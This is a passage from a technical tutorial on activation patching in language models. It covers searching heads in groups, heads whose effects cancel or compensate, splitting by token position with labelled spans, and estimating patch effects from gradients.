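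An analyst can also apply the stepwise idea to prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues describe a procedure that first patches each unit on one pair and ranks the units by the result. It then tests the top units on all the pairs and repeats the process for the rest. The number of top units in each round is the total number of units divided by the number of pairs, so screening and full testing take about the same number of passes. With 36,864 neurons and 100 pairs, each round would test about 369 neurons on all the pairs. The procedure finds large effects early if they appear on many pairs, but it can miss a neuron that matters only for one name.

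### Group testing and sparse regression

Patching units in groups resembles group testing, a method for screening many blood samples for a rare disease. The laboratory mixes several samples and tests the mixture. If the result is negative, it clears all of them, and if it is positive, it runs further tests within the group. Hierarchical follows nearly the same procedure but ranks groups instead of declaring them positive or negative.

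The term "neural group testing" refers to testing groups of inputs, not parts of a model. *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning* (Liang and Zou, 2020) searched for rare inappropriate images by running up to 16 images through a network in one pass, which reduced compute by more than 73%. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (2018) is closer to activation patching. It proposes using group tests to locate the biological neurons that respond to a stimulus, instead of the usual approach of examining every neuron. It also allows for "inhibitors", items that can hide a positive result, which are comparable to model units with negative effects.

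Work on the components of neural networks has mostly used random groups followed by a regression. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) disabled random subsets containing 5% or 10% of a model's components, then fitted a linear model to predict the output from which components were disabled. They tested this on three image classifiers with 2,306 to 82,944 components, using 50,000 to 200,000 subsets, which took more runs than disabling each component once. They wanted to predict the effect of disabling many components together, and the fitted scores did this more accurately than scores from disabling components one at a time. They note that there was no obvious reason to expect a linear model to work, since components interact in highly non-linear ways.

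Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used a similar design to reduce the number of tests. They zeroed the outputs of random subsets of heads, measured accuracy on a task, and fitted a regression with a penalty that sets most heads' scores to zero. If only k of N heads matter and their effects are roughly additive, compressed sensing theory suggests that the number of tests need only grow in proportion to k × log(N/k). They also balanced the subsets so that each head was disabled about equally often, which gave more stable results than purely random subsets.

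The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model with 1,024 heads lost when the five heads that each method selected were disabled. The greedy search needed 5,120 tests and the single sweep needed 1,024.

| Task | Greedy search | Single sweep | Balanced subsets | Tests with subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 100 |
| Coding | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 200 |
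| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 200 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 100 |

Each test takes much more compute than one forward pass, since the maths test, for instance, measures the model's accuracy on 100 problems. On maths and coding, testing subsets found heads that were about as damaging to disable as those found by the single sweep, with at most a fifth as many tests. It did worse on rhyming but much better on swearing, perhaps because disabling several heads at once reveals heads whose role others would normally take over.

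The method is less reliable for listing individual heads. On maths in Llama 3.1-8B, 100 tests recovered on average half of the top two heads from the single sweep and a third of the top five. With 300 tests, it recovered 67% and 53%. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, account for most of the damage, so the ranking of the others matters little. An analyst who wants a full circuit would still need those others. In preliminary experiments, the model performed poorly when the selected heads were kept and most of the rest were disabled.

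A few heads are important for almost every task, and they may also interfere with the tests. In Llama 3.1-8B, disabling head 1.29 or head 1.31 alone reduces maths accuracy by about 81 points. Disabling any subset that contains one of them therefore leaves so little accuracy that the other heads in the subset can hardly reduce it further. Bair and colleagues removed such heads from their task-specific results and studied them separately.

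Their regression treats interactions between heads as noise, but *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates them. It also runs the model with random subsets masked, but fits decision trees to the outputs and extracts the most important combinations from the trees. On a question-answering test with Llama 3.1-8B, this method removed more attention heads than an additive regression did. Interactions within a layer were also more significant in deeper layers.

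Modelling interactions takes more tests. In a comparison by Bair and colleagues, ProxySPEX used 500 tests on the 96 heads of three layers, and their method used 300 tests on all 1,024 heads. Disabling the five heads that each method chose reduced maths accuracy by 41.9 and 41.1 points. The original ProxySPEX work used 5,000 tests for every three layers, so the smaller budget may have put ProxySPEX at a disadvantage.

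Butler and colleagues also found that important combinations usually contain smaller combinations that are important too. When they removed one member from one of the strongest interactions, the remaining combination was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. They measured interactions among words and image patches in a model's input, not among its heads or neurons. If the same pattern holds for model components, a search that begins by measuring each component's effect separately should find at least one member of most important combinations.

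## Effects that a coarse unit hides

A search that splits only high-scoring units misses everything inside low-scoring ones. Suppose one head in an attention layer changes the logit difference by +2.0, another changes it by −1.9, and the other ten have no effect. If the effects add up, the layer scores 0.1. An analyst who splits only layers that score above 0.5 will discard this layer, along with two heads that would probably have ranked near the top in a full sweep. Ranking layers by absolute score doesn't help, because the two effects cancel before the analyst takes the absolute value. Averaging over more prompt pairs doesn't help either if the heads oppose each other on every pair. Effects at different token positions can cancel in the same way, as the next section shows.

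### Opposing heads in one layer

Two heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small have opposite effects on the John and Mary task. Head 10.0, one of the three name movers, raises the logit of the recipient's name. Head 10.7 attends to the same name but lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues call it a negative name mover and found a second one, 11.10, in the next layer.

"Interpretability in the Wild" measured these effects inside its 26-head circuit, with every head outside the circuit already knocked out. With head 9.9 removed, also removing 10.0 lowered the logit difference from 2.26 to 1.91. With 11.10 removed, also removing 10.7 raised it from 3.13 to 4.07. In these settings, 10.0 contributes about +0.35 and 10.7 about −0.94. Their sum, −0.59, is only a rough guide to a score for layer 10, because the two figures were measured with different heads already removed and the layer also holds four backup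 heads. A search would probably still split a layer with that score, but an analyst who stopped at layers would conclude that layer 10 works against the right answer and would miss the name mover, 10.0.

The effects of heads can cancel more closely in groups that span several layers. In the same set of measurements, the circuit has a logit difference of 2.62 with nothing removed. The reported 87% figure implies 3.10, so the changes are safer to rely on than the absolute values. Removing heads 9.9 and 10.0 together lowers the logit difference by 0.71, and removing 10.7 alone raises it by 0.65. If these effects were additive, removing a random block that contained all three heads would lower it by only 0.06.

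In practice they would not add up exactly, because 10.7 responds to the name movers in layer 9. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied this head on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism explains 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. In the John and Mary task, the copied word is the right answer, so the same mechanism lowers the right answer's logit. We should therefore expect similar opposition on other tasks where the model copies its answer from the prompt.

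A score for a whole circuit can also hide heads with opposing effects. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative name movers or backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. Presumably the omissions offset each other, since some of the missing heads raise the logit difference and others lower it. When they removed whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, the simpler circuit matched the model less closely than the 26-head circuit did, because it lacked the model's backup heads.

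The choice of metric can also hide one side of an opposing pair. When Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the right name instead of the logit difference, they missed head 11.10. The corrupted prompt had already reduced that probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The head scored −0.022, which did not reach their cutoff of −0.027 for a negative head. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they missed both negative heads with this metric but still found them with the logit difference.

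### One head with several jobs

Some heads contribute to the answer in more than one way, and a single score combines these contributions. For example, the four middle heads in the John and Mary circuit carry both the repeated name and its position. The table shows the logit differences that Wang and colleagues measured after patching these heads from prompts that preserved, randomised or inverted each signal.

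| Position signal | Original name signal | Random name signal | Inverted name signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Inverted | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these values with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as +1 if original and −1 if inverted, and a random name signal counts as 0. A patch that inverts both signals changes the logit difference by 6.71. By this formula, about 70% of that change comes from the position signal, which cannot be determined from the total alone.

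An analyst can also split the head itself instead of building more specific prompts. After a head averages its values, each number in the result scales a fixed output vector, much as a neuron does. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls each such number an output channel. Using a task in which models judge statements true or false, it labels each channel by the tokens whose logits the output vector would raise or lower most. In head 27 of layer 28 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one channel promotes "total" and suppresses "True", while another promotes "True" and "truly". Patching the whole head replaces both channels at once.

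However, these labels come from the model's weights, and a channel's effect reverses when its number is negative. The labels show that one head can push both toward and away from the same answer, but they don't show that the two channels cancel on any particular statement.

Causal tests by Ahmad and colleagues show that individual neurons can have opposing effects. In Gemma-2-9B-it, two neurons account for 53.9% of the model's total effect on the verdict. Neuron 7088 in a later layer, layer 38, contributes −2.1, which opposes the verdict those two support. A patch covering all three neurons would show only their combined effect.

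A head that affects several tasks may perform only one function. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses names in the John and Mary task and the correct continuation of repeated random sequences, and it ranks first among the model's heads on both measures. McDougall and colleagues attribute both results to copy suppression. An analyst who studied only one of the tasks might have described a mechanism specific to that task.

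### Units that compensate for one another

Finer units can produce the opposite error, where every unit looks unimportant although the group matters, as with the name movers and their backups. This can happen because other parts of the model compensate when a unit is removed, which researchers call self-repair. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

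In the John and Mary circuit, compensation can reverse the sign of a head's score. Removing name movers 9.9 and 10.0 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 and 0.35, but then removing the third, 9.6, raises it by 0.20, so removing all three lowers it by only 0.51. Wang and colleagues then removed six of the eight backup heads in turn, and the logit difference fell from 2.11 to 0.81. Each removal lowered it by 0.12 to 0.42, and the total drop of 1.30 was more than twice the drop from removing the name movers.

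Two kinds of head make up for the missing name movers. Backup heads raise the logits of names they attend to. They attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes them attend to the name more and copy it more. Negative heads suppress the names they attend to, and removing the name movers makes them attend to the name less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and measured how much the direct contribution of each later head changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

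Why models develop this behaviour remains unclear. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and could lead it to develop backup components. But McDougall and colleagues still found copy suppression, though it was weaker, in models trained without dropout, so dropout is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a compensating unit is already active before an analyst removes anything. They changed the signal in an important upstream neuron by controlled amounts and measured each downstream unit's contribution to the right answer. For most units, the results lay close to a straight line:

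contribution = own + γ × λ

The upstream signal λ is +1 in the normal run, −1 when the neuron has its value from the matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. Each downstream unit has a slope γ, and a unit with negative γ opposes the upstream signal. For example, a unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in the normal run, 0.5 when λ is 0, and 1.0 when λ is −1. A sweep of the unmodified model would score this unit as zero, even though it would hide part of the upstream neuron's importance.

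Of the 81 downstream directions tested across four models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines predicted results at intermediate signal strengths with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in the John and Mary task also responded linearly, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence that some compensation is a fixed response rather than a backup that switches on at some threshold. But the evidence covers a narrow range of behaviour, because the main experiments used one true-or-false task and directions chosen for their readable labels, and the linear fit holds only for λ between −1 and +1.

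Patching from the matched prompt always sets λ to −1, but replacing an activation with zero or an average gives a different λ for each pair. With those replacements, differences in measured compensation may partly reflect the size of the disturbance.

Using larger units does not always remove the problem. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes compensation between whole layers. Compensation tracked an attention layer's direct effect closely only at intermediate depths. The match was closest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and ablated networks. A sweep over layers can therefore underestimate a layer, just as a sweep over heads can underestimate a head.

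### Patching windows of layers

Patching several neighbouring layers together can reveal effects that patching them one at a time does not. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 XL, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the subject with noise, restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token and measured the probability of the right answer. For each window of layers, they compared the effect of restoring the whole window with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately.

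| Layers in the window | Highest joint effect ÷ highest summed effect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, around layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest two possible reasons why restoring a window of several layers produced a stronger one. It may stop corrupted information from passing through the layers in between, which restoring one layer cannot do. The layers may also perform a computation together that none can perform alone.

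Some of the gap could come from the metric, since probabilities are not additive even when logits are. But the metric probably doesn't explain all of the gap, because joint patching typically gave a peak at least 20% higher across the metrics, window sizes and kinds of corruption tested.

A high window score applies to the window as a whole. With a window of 10 layers, one important layer raises the score of every window that includes it, so that layer may look like a broad important region on the resulting map. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so either sweep takes about 48 passes per prompt pair, and summing the single-layer scores requires no further passes. Window sweeps take few passes because each window contains only neighbouring layers, so they can miss joint effects of distant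 layers.

### Comparing units of unequal size

A ranking can also mislead when its units differ in size. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how models choose a tool, such as a weather service. They ran pairs of requests that needed different tools and swapped the output of one head or one MLP layer at a time. They measured the change in the score of the original tool's first token, averaged over 10 pairs of tools. The per-unit averages in the next table are the totals divided by the number of units.

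| | Gemma 3 4B: heads | Gemma 3 4B: MLP layers | Qwen 3 4B: heads | Qwen 3 4B: MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 272 | 34 | 1,152 | 36 |
| Sum of effects | 73.3 | 17.8 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| Average effect | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.022 | 0.094 |
| Largest effect | 6.48 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Sum of the five largest | 16.1 | 6.8 | 1.45 | 1.49 |

Attention heads account for 80% of the total effect in Gemma and 88% in Qwen, but an average MLP layer has 1.94 times the effect of an average head in Gemma and 4.19 times in Qwen. Both comparisons are valid, but they use attention units of different sizes. Each model has as many attention layers as MLP layers, so comparing totals amounts to comparing whole attention layers with whole MLP layers, provided that the heads' effects add up. Comparing averages sets an MLP layer against a single head, which is one eighth of an attention layer in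 Gemma and one thirty-second in Qwen.

Wu and colleagues prefer to compare the strongest units, since a model with more heads would have a larger total. The strongest heads have clearly larger effects than the strongest MLP layers in Gemma, and about equal effects in Qwen. Even in Qwen, the effect is more concentrated in the heads, because a head is a much smaller part of the model than an MLP layer.

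A separate experiment in the same study used units of equal rank. In both models, swapping the whole output of a middle attention layer at the last prompt token changed the gap between the two tools' scores by about 40% of its original size. For Qwen, this is consistent with many heads each contributing a little, though the two experiments used different measures.

An analyst who ranks attention heads and MLP layers in one list is likely to split too many MLP layers, and each split adds thousands of neurons to the search. Ranking the two separately avoids this and takes no extra passes. Patching whole attention layers as well allows a direct comparison with MLP layers, but takes 34 extra passes per prompt pair in Gemma and 36 in Qwen.

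### Checks and their costs

Suppose an analyst searches GPT-2 small by patching each of its 12 attention layers, then each head in the four layers with the largest effects. This takes 60 passes per prompt pair and leaves the 96 heads in the other eight layers individually untested. Four checks can reveal what the search missed.

**Patching in both directions** means repeating the search with clean and corrupted activations exchanged, which takes another 60 passes. It can reveal redundant heads, but not heads whose effects cancel. If the effects are additive, patching the layer in the opening example changes the metric by only 0.1 in either direction.

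The analyst can check the discarded branches by patching some of their 96 untested heads at random. A sample of 24 has a 44% chance of including at least one head from a cancelling pair. Splitting two of the eight discarded layers into heads also takes 24 passes, but has only a 25% chance of finding the pair, because both heads are in the same layer. If none of the 24 sampled heads has a large effect, the analyst can rule out ten or more such heads among the 96 with about 95% confidence, but cannot rule out just two.

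Regrouping the units at random can separate heads whose effects cancel. If the analyst assigns all 144 heads at random to 12 groups of 12, two particular heads land in the same group only 8% of the time. Patching the groups takes 12 passes. If the heads with effects of +2.0 and −1.9 are in different groups, both groups should stand out, and patching each head in those groups takes another 24 passes. The effects of other heads may cancel in the new groups, so a second random grouping is worthwhile when the first reveals no effect.

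Patching the top ten heads together takes one pass per prompt pair. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the heads' separate effects, the heads interact. Testing every pair of those ten heads takes 45 passes per prompt pair, and testing every pair among all 144 heads takes 10,296, so the analyst has to choose which groups to test.

The choice of which heads to remove can determine whether a circuit passes. Wang and colleagues removed the same subsets of heads from their circuit and from the full model, then compared the two logit differences. A large gap would mean that the model had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as the name movers, gave small gaps. They also ran a greedy search, which considered 10 randomly chosen heads at each step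 and added the one that widened the gap most. It found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Each step takes up to 20 passes per prompt, one through the circuit and one through the model for each candidate. Most of the subsets it found mixed heads from several classes, so an analyst would have been unlikely to choose them by hand.

In GPT-2 small, patching the 96 remaining heads individually takes fewer passes than running all four checks, and it is the surest way to find heads that cancel. Individual patching does not detect compensation, so joint patches are still useful after a full sweep. In larger models, testing heads in groups can take fewer passes. In Llama 3.1-8B, splitting four of the 32 attention layers leaves 896 heads untested. Sorting all 1,024 heads into 32 random groups and splitting two of the groups takes 96 passes, about a ninth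 as many as testing those 896 heads individually. However, the combined small effects of the 32 heads in each group can hide a moderately important head.

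## Splitting by token position

An attention head runs at every token position, and most sweeps over heads overwrite its output at all positions at once. The score measures the combined effect, so it doesn't show where in the prompt the head acts. In GPT-2 small, heads 3.0 and 8.6 both matter for the John and Mary task, but 3.0 acts at the second name and 8.6 at the final "to". Patching each head at one position at a time reveals this difference.

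Splitting a head's output by position shows only where the head writes. To find where head 8.6 reads the information it moves, an analyst also has to patch the head's keys or values by position.

The positions before the giver need no test because, as Nanda notes, they are unchanged in the running example. That leaves five of the 15 positions ("John", "gave", "the", "bag" and "to"), so splitting a head by position takes five passes.

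### What a total over positions hides

If effects are additive, a head's score across all positions is the sum of its scores at each position, so effects of opposite sign cancel. Haklay and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores for three connections at two positions. One connection scores +100 at the first position and −100 at the second, for a total of 0. It ranks below the other two, whose totals are 4 and 2, although its effects at each position are by far the largest.

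Ranking by total can also favour connections with small effects at many positions over those with a large effect at one. In a second invented example, a connection that scores 2 at one position and 0 at the other totals 2, so it ranks below one that scores 1.5 at both and totals 3.

Haklay and colleagues then looked for both problems in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, using gradient estimates of each connection's effect. To measure cancellation, they ranked connections by the sum of their absolute scores across positions, then ranked them again after letting positive and negative scores cancel within each prompt. To measure the bias towards small, widespread effects, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any one position. The table shows the share of top-ranked connections that changed. The control columns show how much the ranking changed when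 they applied the same method to different subsets of the data.

| Connections compared | Cancellation | Control | Widespread small effects | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

If the ranking covered all 32,491 connections, the top 1% contains about 325. Cancellation across positions changes which connections fill about 56 of these places, and resampling the data changes about 13. The comparison doesn't show which ranking is closer to the true effects, since both rely on estimates. Summing absolute scores also introduces a bias, because random errors at different positions no longer cancel.

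A circuit that doesn't distinguish between token positions also includes each head at every position. The 26 heads of the John and Mary circuit make up 18% of all head-position pairs when counted at every position, compared with 1.1% when counted only where they act.

Miller and colleagues point out that when a circuit specifies token positions, a test can ablate every position or only those outside the specified set. A circuit may therefore pass one test and fail the other.

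### Matching positions across prompts

Scores for single positions are hard to average over prompts. If one prompt is about "the war" and another about "the Black Plague", every later word in the second prompt shifts by at least one position. An average for position 5 would then mix scores for words with different roles.

The two prompts in a pair also have to line up by position, because a patch at position 5 copies whatever the other run computed at position 5. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, therefore checks that the clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens before starting a search. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) keeps its corrupted prompts as long as the clean ones for the same reason.

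**Fixed templates** give every prompt the same layout. In Wessel's experiment on three-token patterns, each example takes up six tokens: three words, two separators and a line break. Counting examples from zero, the last word of example i is at position 6i + 4, or 6i + 5 if the model adds a marker at the start. To keep this formula exact, Wessel used only words that the model reads as a single token and that don't merge with the separator, and checked the length of every prompt.

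However, the result may apply only to that template. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found separate circuits for 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different templates. The circuits differed between templates, and the paper concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable.

But different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept a copying task fixed and varied only how common the words were. The circuits they found had different connections but worked about equally well on common and rare words. They didn't split the circuits by position, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses the same connection at different positions for different words.

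**Naming positions by role** lets the template vary. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates for the John and Mary task and identified five single-token roles common to all of them: the recipient, the giver's first mention, the token after that, the giver's second mention and the last token. The analyst averages scores for the giver's second mention wherever it falls. These roles were enough to find a faithful circuit, but someone had to choose them by hand, and the other tokens have no label.

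A role can also cover several tokens. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studied prompts with worked examples in Gemma 2-2B and treated each example's input as one position and its output as another, however many tokens they contained. Connections between tokens within one role stayed in the circuit automatically, so the experiment tested only the flow of information between roles.

### Labelled spans

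Haklay and colleagues extend this idea to the whole prompt. They divide it into spans, which are runs of consecutive tokens with one label. A list of spans for a dataset is called a schema. Every token must belong to exactly one span, and the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. Their hand-made schema divides the running example into nine spans:

When / John / and / Mary / went / to the store, / John / gave the bag / to

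For each prompt, they first score the connections between individual tokens, then add up the scores that fall between the same two spans:

score(A → B) = average over prompts of the summed scores of all connections from tokens in A to tokens in B

A connection can start and end in the same span. To build the circuit, they start from the logits at the last position and repeatedly add, from the connections that lead into a part already included, the one with the largest absolute score. They then remove any part that has no path back to the input. To test the circuit on a prompt, they expand each selected span connection into all of its token connections and ablate the rest.

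Scores can still cancel inside a span, so its boundaries matter. The order rule also creates a problem when the recipient's name comes first in some prompts and second in others. A schema could cover both orders by putting the two names in one span, but that would mix their signals. Haklay and colleagues treated the two orders as separate datasets instead.

### Assigning the spans automatically

Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of both the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do it. It proposed a schema for each of three groups of five prompts, then merged the three into one. If it could not apply the merged schema to at least 80% of the 15 prompts, it started again. Once a schema passed, it labelled every prompt in the dataset, and a program checked that the spans were in order and covered each token once.

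In one version, they also told Claude which tokens mattered to the model under study. They multiplied each token's encoding by the gradient of the metric and used the size of the result as the token's importance score. They then applied a softmax, which rescales the scores to sum to 1, and marked every token that scored above 1/n in a prompt of n tokens. They told Claude to give a token its own span if it was marked in many prompts.

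This improved the schema for a task called Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" so that the second year is later. Without the marks, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span, but with them it separated "17" from "41", as the hand-made schema does.

The main quality scores come from the best of three runs for each setting. In those runs, 92.4% to 100% of prompts passed the automatic checks. A human who applied the same schemas agreed with 81.5% to 100% of the span labels. In one of the other runs, only 48.1% of prompts passed. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o never met the thresholds.

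### Circuit size and faithfulness

Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it.

| Task | Models | What the circuit should reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | GPT-2 small, Llama 3 8B | Correct recipient |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | A later year |
| Winobias | Llama 3 8B | A wrong answer based on a gender stereotype |

Llama could not do Greater-Than because it splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, while the prompts end after the year's first two digits. In one Winobias prompt, the doctor offers apples to the nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to identify whom "she" refers to. Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts where the model gave a wrong, stereotyped answer, such as choosing the nurse instead of the doctor.

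The paper measures faithfulness in two ways. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's metric divided by the full model's. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model predict the same next token. On all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness with far fewer connections than position-blind ones. The paper plots these results for circuits with 32 to about 131,000 connections in GPT-2 small and about 2,000 to 8.4 million in Llama. For Greater-Than, it reports similar faithfulness with "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges".

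Part of this reduction comes from how connections are counted. A position-blind circuit includes each selected connection at every position, so on a 12-token Greater-Than prompt, a connection that matters at only one position presumably counts 12 times, which could explain a factor of about 12. A larger reduction would have to come from a better choice of connections.

Schemas made with the importance marks did about as well as hand-made ones. On the John and Mary task in Llama, the automatic schemas were slightly better, perhaps because the hand-made one was designed for GPT-2 small. The differences between schemas on this task were small, though, and all the schemas did better than the position-blind circuits.

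Small Winobias circuits often gave the correct answer, although the full model gave the biased one on every prompt in the set. Biased answers became more common as the circuits grew, and the effect was strongest in circuits that distinguished token positions. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components push towards both answers at once.

### Position-aware circuits in larger models

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models rated texts on five tasks, such as judging grammar or the sentiment of a review. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections in a corrupted run recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. For Gemma 3 27B on one task, five connections were enough. The method failed for Gemma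 3 12B on two tasks, where recovery stayed near zero.

Random connections recovered almost nothing, so the small circuits are a real result. But the main test didn't compare them with position-blind circuits, so it doesn't measure how much splitting by position contributed.

Feldhus and colleagues also had to keep scores from cancelling out across prompts. The clean prompt had the higher rating in half of their pairs and the corrupted prompt had it in the other half, so a connection's effect had opposite signs in the two halves. They corrected for this before adding the scores.

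Their circuits changed less with wording than the template results above would suggest. When they paraphrased the instructions, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the prompt's field labels noticeably reduced the overlap. The template study may have found more change because it compared circuits for single prompts, while they averaged over many prompts.

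### Positions first or heads first

Suppose a model has H heads and the prompt has P positions that could matter. Starting with positions means patching all heads together at each one. If h heads or p positions survive the first round, the two orders take this many passes:

heads first = H + h × P

positions first = P + p × H

If the same share of units survives the first round in either order, the second round takes the same number of passes, so starting with the less numerous kind of unit takes fewer passes overall. The shares usually differ, however. In the running example, excluding the unchanged positions reduces the earlier totals to 144 + 10 × 5 = 194 passes for heads first if ten heads survive, and 5 + 2 × 144 = 293 for positions first if two positions survive. With two surviving positions, heads first takes fewer passes as long as fewer than 30 heads survive. If only one position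 survives, positions first takes 149 passes, and heads first takes at least as many.

A third route starts with the residual-stream sweep, which takes 60 passes for five positions and 12 layers. In the sweep, the move from the second name to "to" appears around layers 7 and 8, so the analyst can then patch heads in layers 0 to 6 at the second name, those in layers 9 to 11 at "to", and those in layers 7 and 8 at both. This takes another 168 passes, for a total of 228. That is slightly more than searching heads first, but this route tests every head at a likely position and doesn't discard a head because its effects cancel across positions.

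The order also determines which effects the search can miss. Searching heads first can discard a head that has opposite effects at two positions, while searching positions first can discard a position where several heads have opposing effects. When the two orders take about the same amount of compute, the analyst should start with the units whose parts are less likely to cancel each other out.

### Prompts of thousands of tokens

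Splitting even a few heads by position takes a lot of compute on long prompts. For example, a search of Llama 3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, on an 8,192-token prompt might leave ten heads and two positions.

| Order | Calculation | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, then positions | 1,024 + 10 × 8,192 | 82,944 |
| Positions, then heads | 8,192 + 2 × 1,024 | 10,240 |
| Blocks of 64 tokens, then positions, then heads | 128 + 2 × 64 + 2 × 1,024 | 2,304 |

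Searching positions first now takes much less compute, and grouping neighbouring tokens into blocks reduces it further. The blocks could also follow sentences or documents, which would make their scores easier to interpret. But testing a whole block can still miss effects inside it, as can testing random groups of heads.

Each pass also takes more compute, since it processes 546 times as many tokens as a 15-token prompt. If the prompts differ near the beginning, almost every position could matter. An analyst can avoid much of this computation by placing the difference near the end. For example, if the prompts first differ at token 8,000, only the last 193 positions need testing, and the model can reuse the saved keys and values for all earlier tokens.

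Searches over connections grow even faster. Haklay and colleagues count three links per head for each pair of positions, one each for the query, key and value. In Llama 3.1-8B, these links outnumber the connections within positions once a prompt exceeds about 1,000 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, there are about 100 billion links between positions and 13 billion connections within them. The largest graph in their experiments has 33.8 million connections, which corresponds to a prompt of only about 21 tokens.

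Spans reduce the size of the final circuit, since a prompt with 20 spans produces a graph as small as a 20-token prompt does. They don't reduce the computation needed for scoring in this method, because it evaluates every connection between tokens before adding up the scores for each span.

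## Estimating every patch from one gradient

Haklay and colleagues could score graphs with up to 33.8 million connections because they estimated the effects from gradients instead of patching each connection. The simplest such method is attribution patching, which Nanda introduced. It runs the model forwards twice and backwards once, then estimates the effect of patching every unit from the results. The analyst can then check the highest-scoring units by patching them directly, a step called verification.

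### From a patch to a gradient

Suppose an analyst patches one unit in the corrupted run and changes nothing else. The metric then depends only on the unit's activation, a, so we can write it as a function m(a). Before normalisation, the effect of the patch is

true effect = m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted)

The first term takes a new forward pass for every unit. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids this by replacing m with a straight-line approximation at the corrupted value:

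m(a_clean) ≈ m(a_corrupted) + (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇m(a_corrupted)

Subtracting m(a_corrupted) from both sides gives

estimate = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇m(a_corrupted)

Each entry of the gradient ∇m is the rate at which the metric changes as the corresponding number in the activation increases. The dot product multiplies each rate by the change in its number and adds the results. For example, suppose a unit with two numbers changes from (1.0, 0.5) to (1.4, 0.3), and the gradient is (3, −2). The estimate is 0.4 × 3 + (−0.2) × (−2) = 1.6. On the prompts where the clean and corrupted metrics differ by 6.539, dividing by that gap gives an effect of about 0.24.

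To estimate the effect of patching corrupted activations into the clean run, the analyst takes the gradient in the clean run instead.

A single backward pass provides the gradients for every unit. It uses backpropagation, the procedure used in training to work out how to adjust a model's weights, which goes from the output back to the input and computes the gradient for each activation along the way. All these gradients describe the same unpatched run, so the analyst doesn't need a separate pass for each unit. The two forward passes provide the clean and corrupted activations. Each unit's estimate then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

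### The size of the saving

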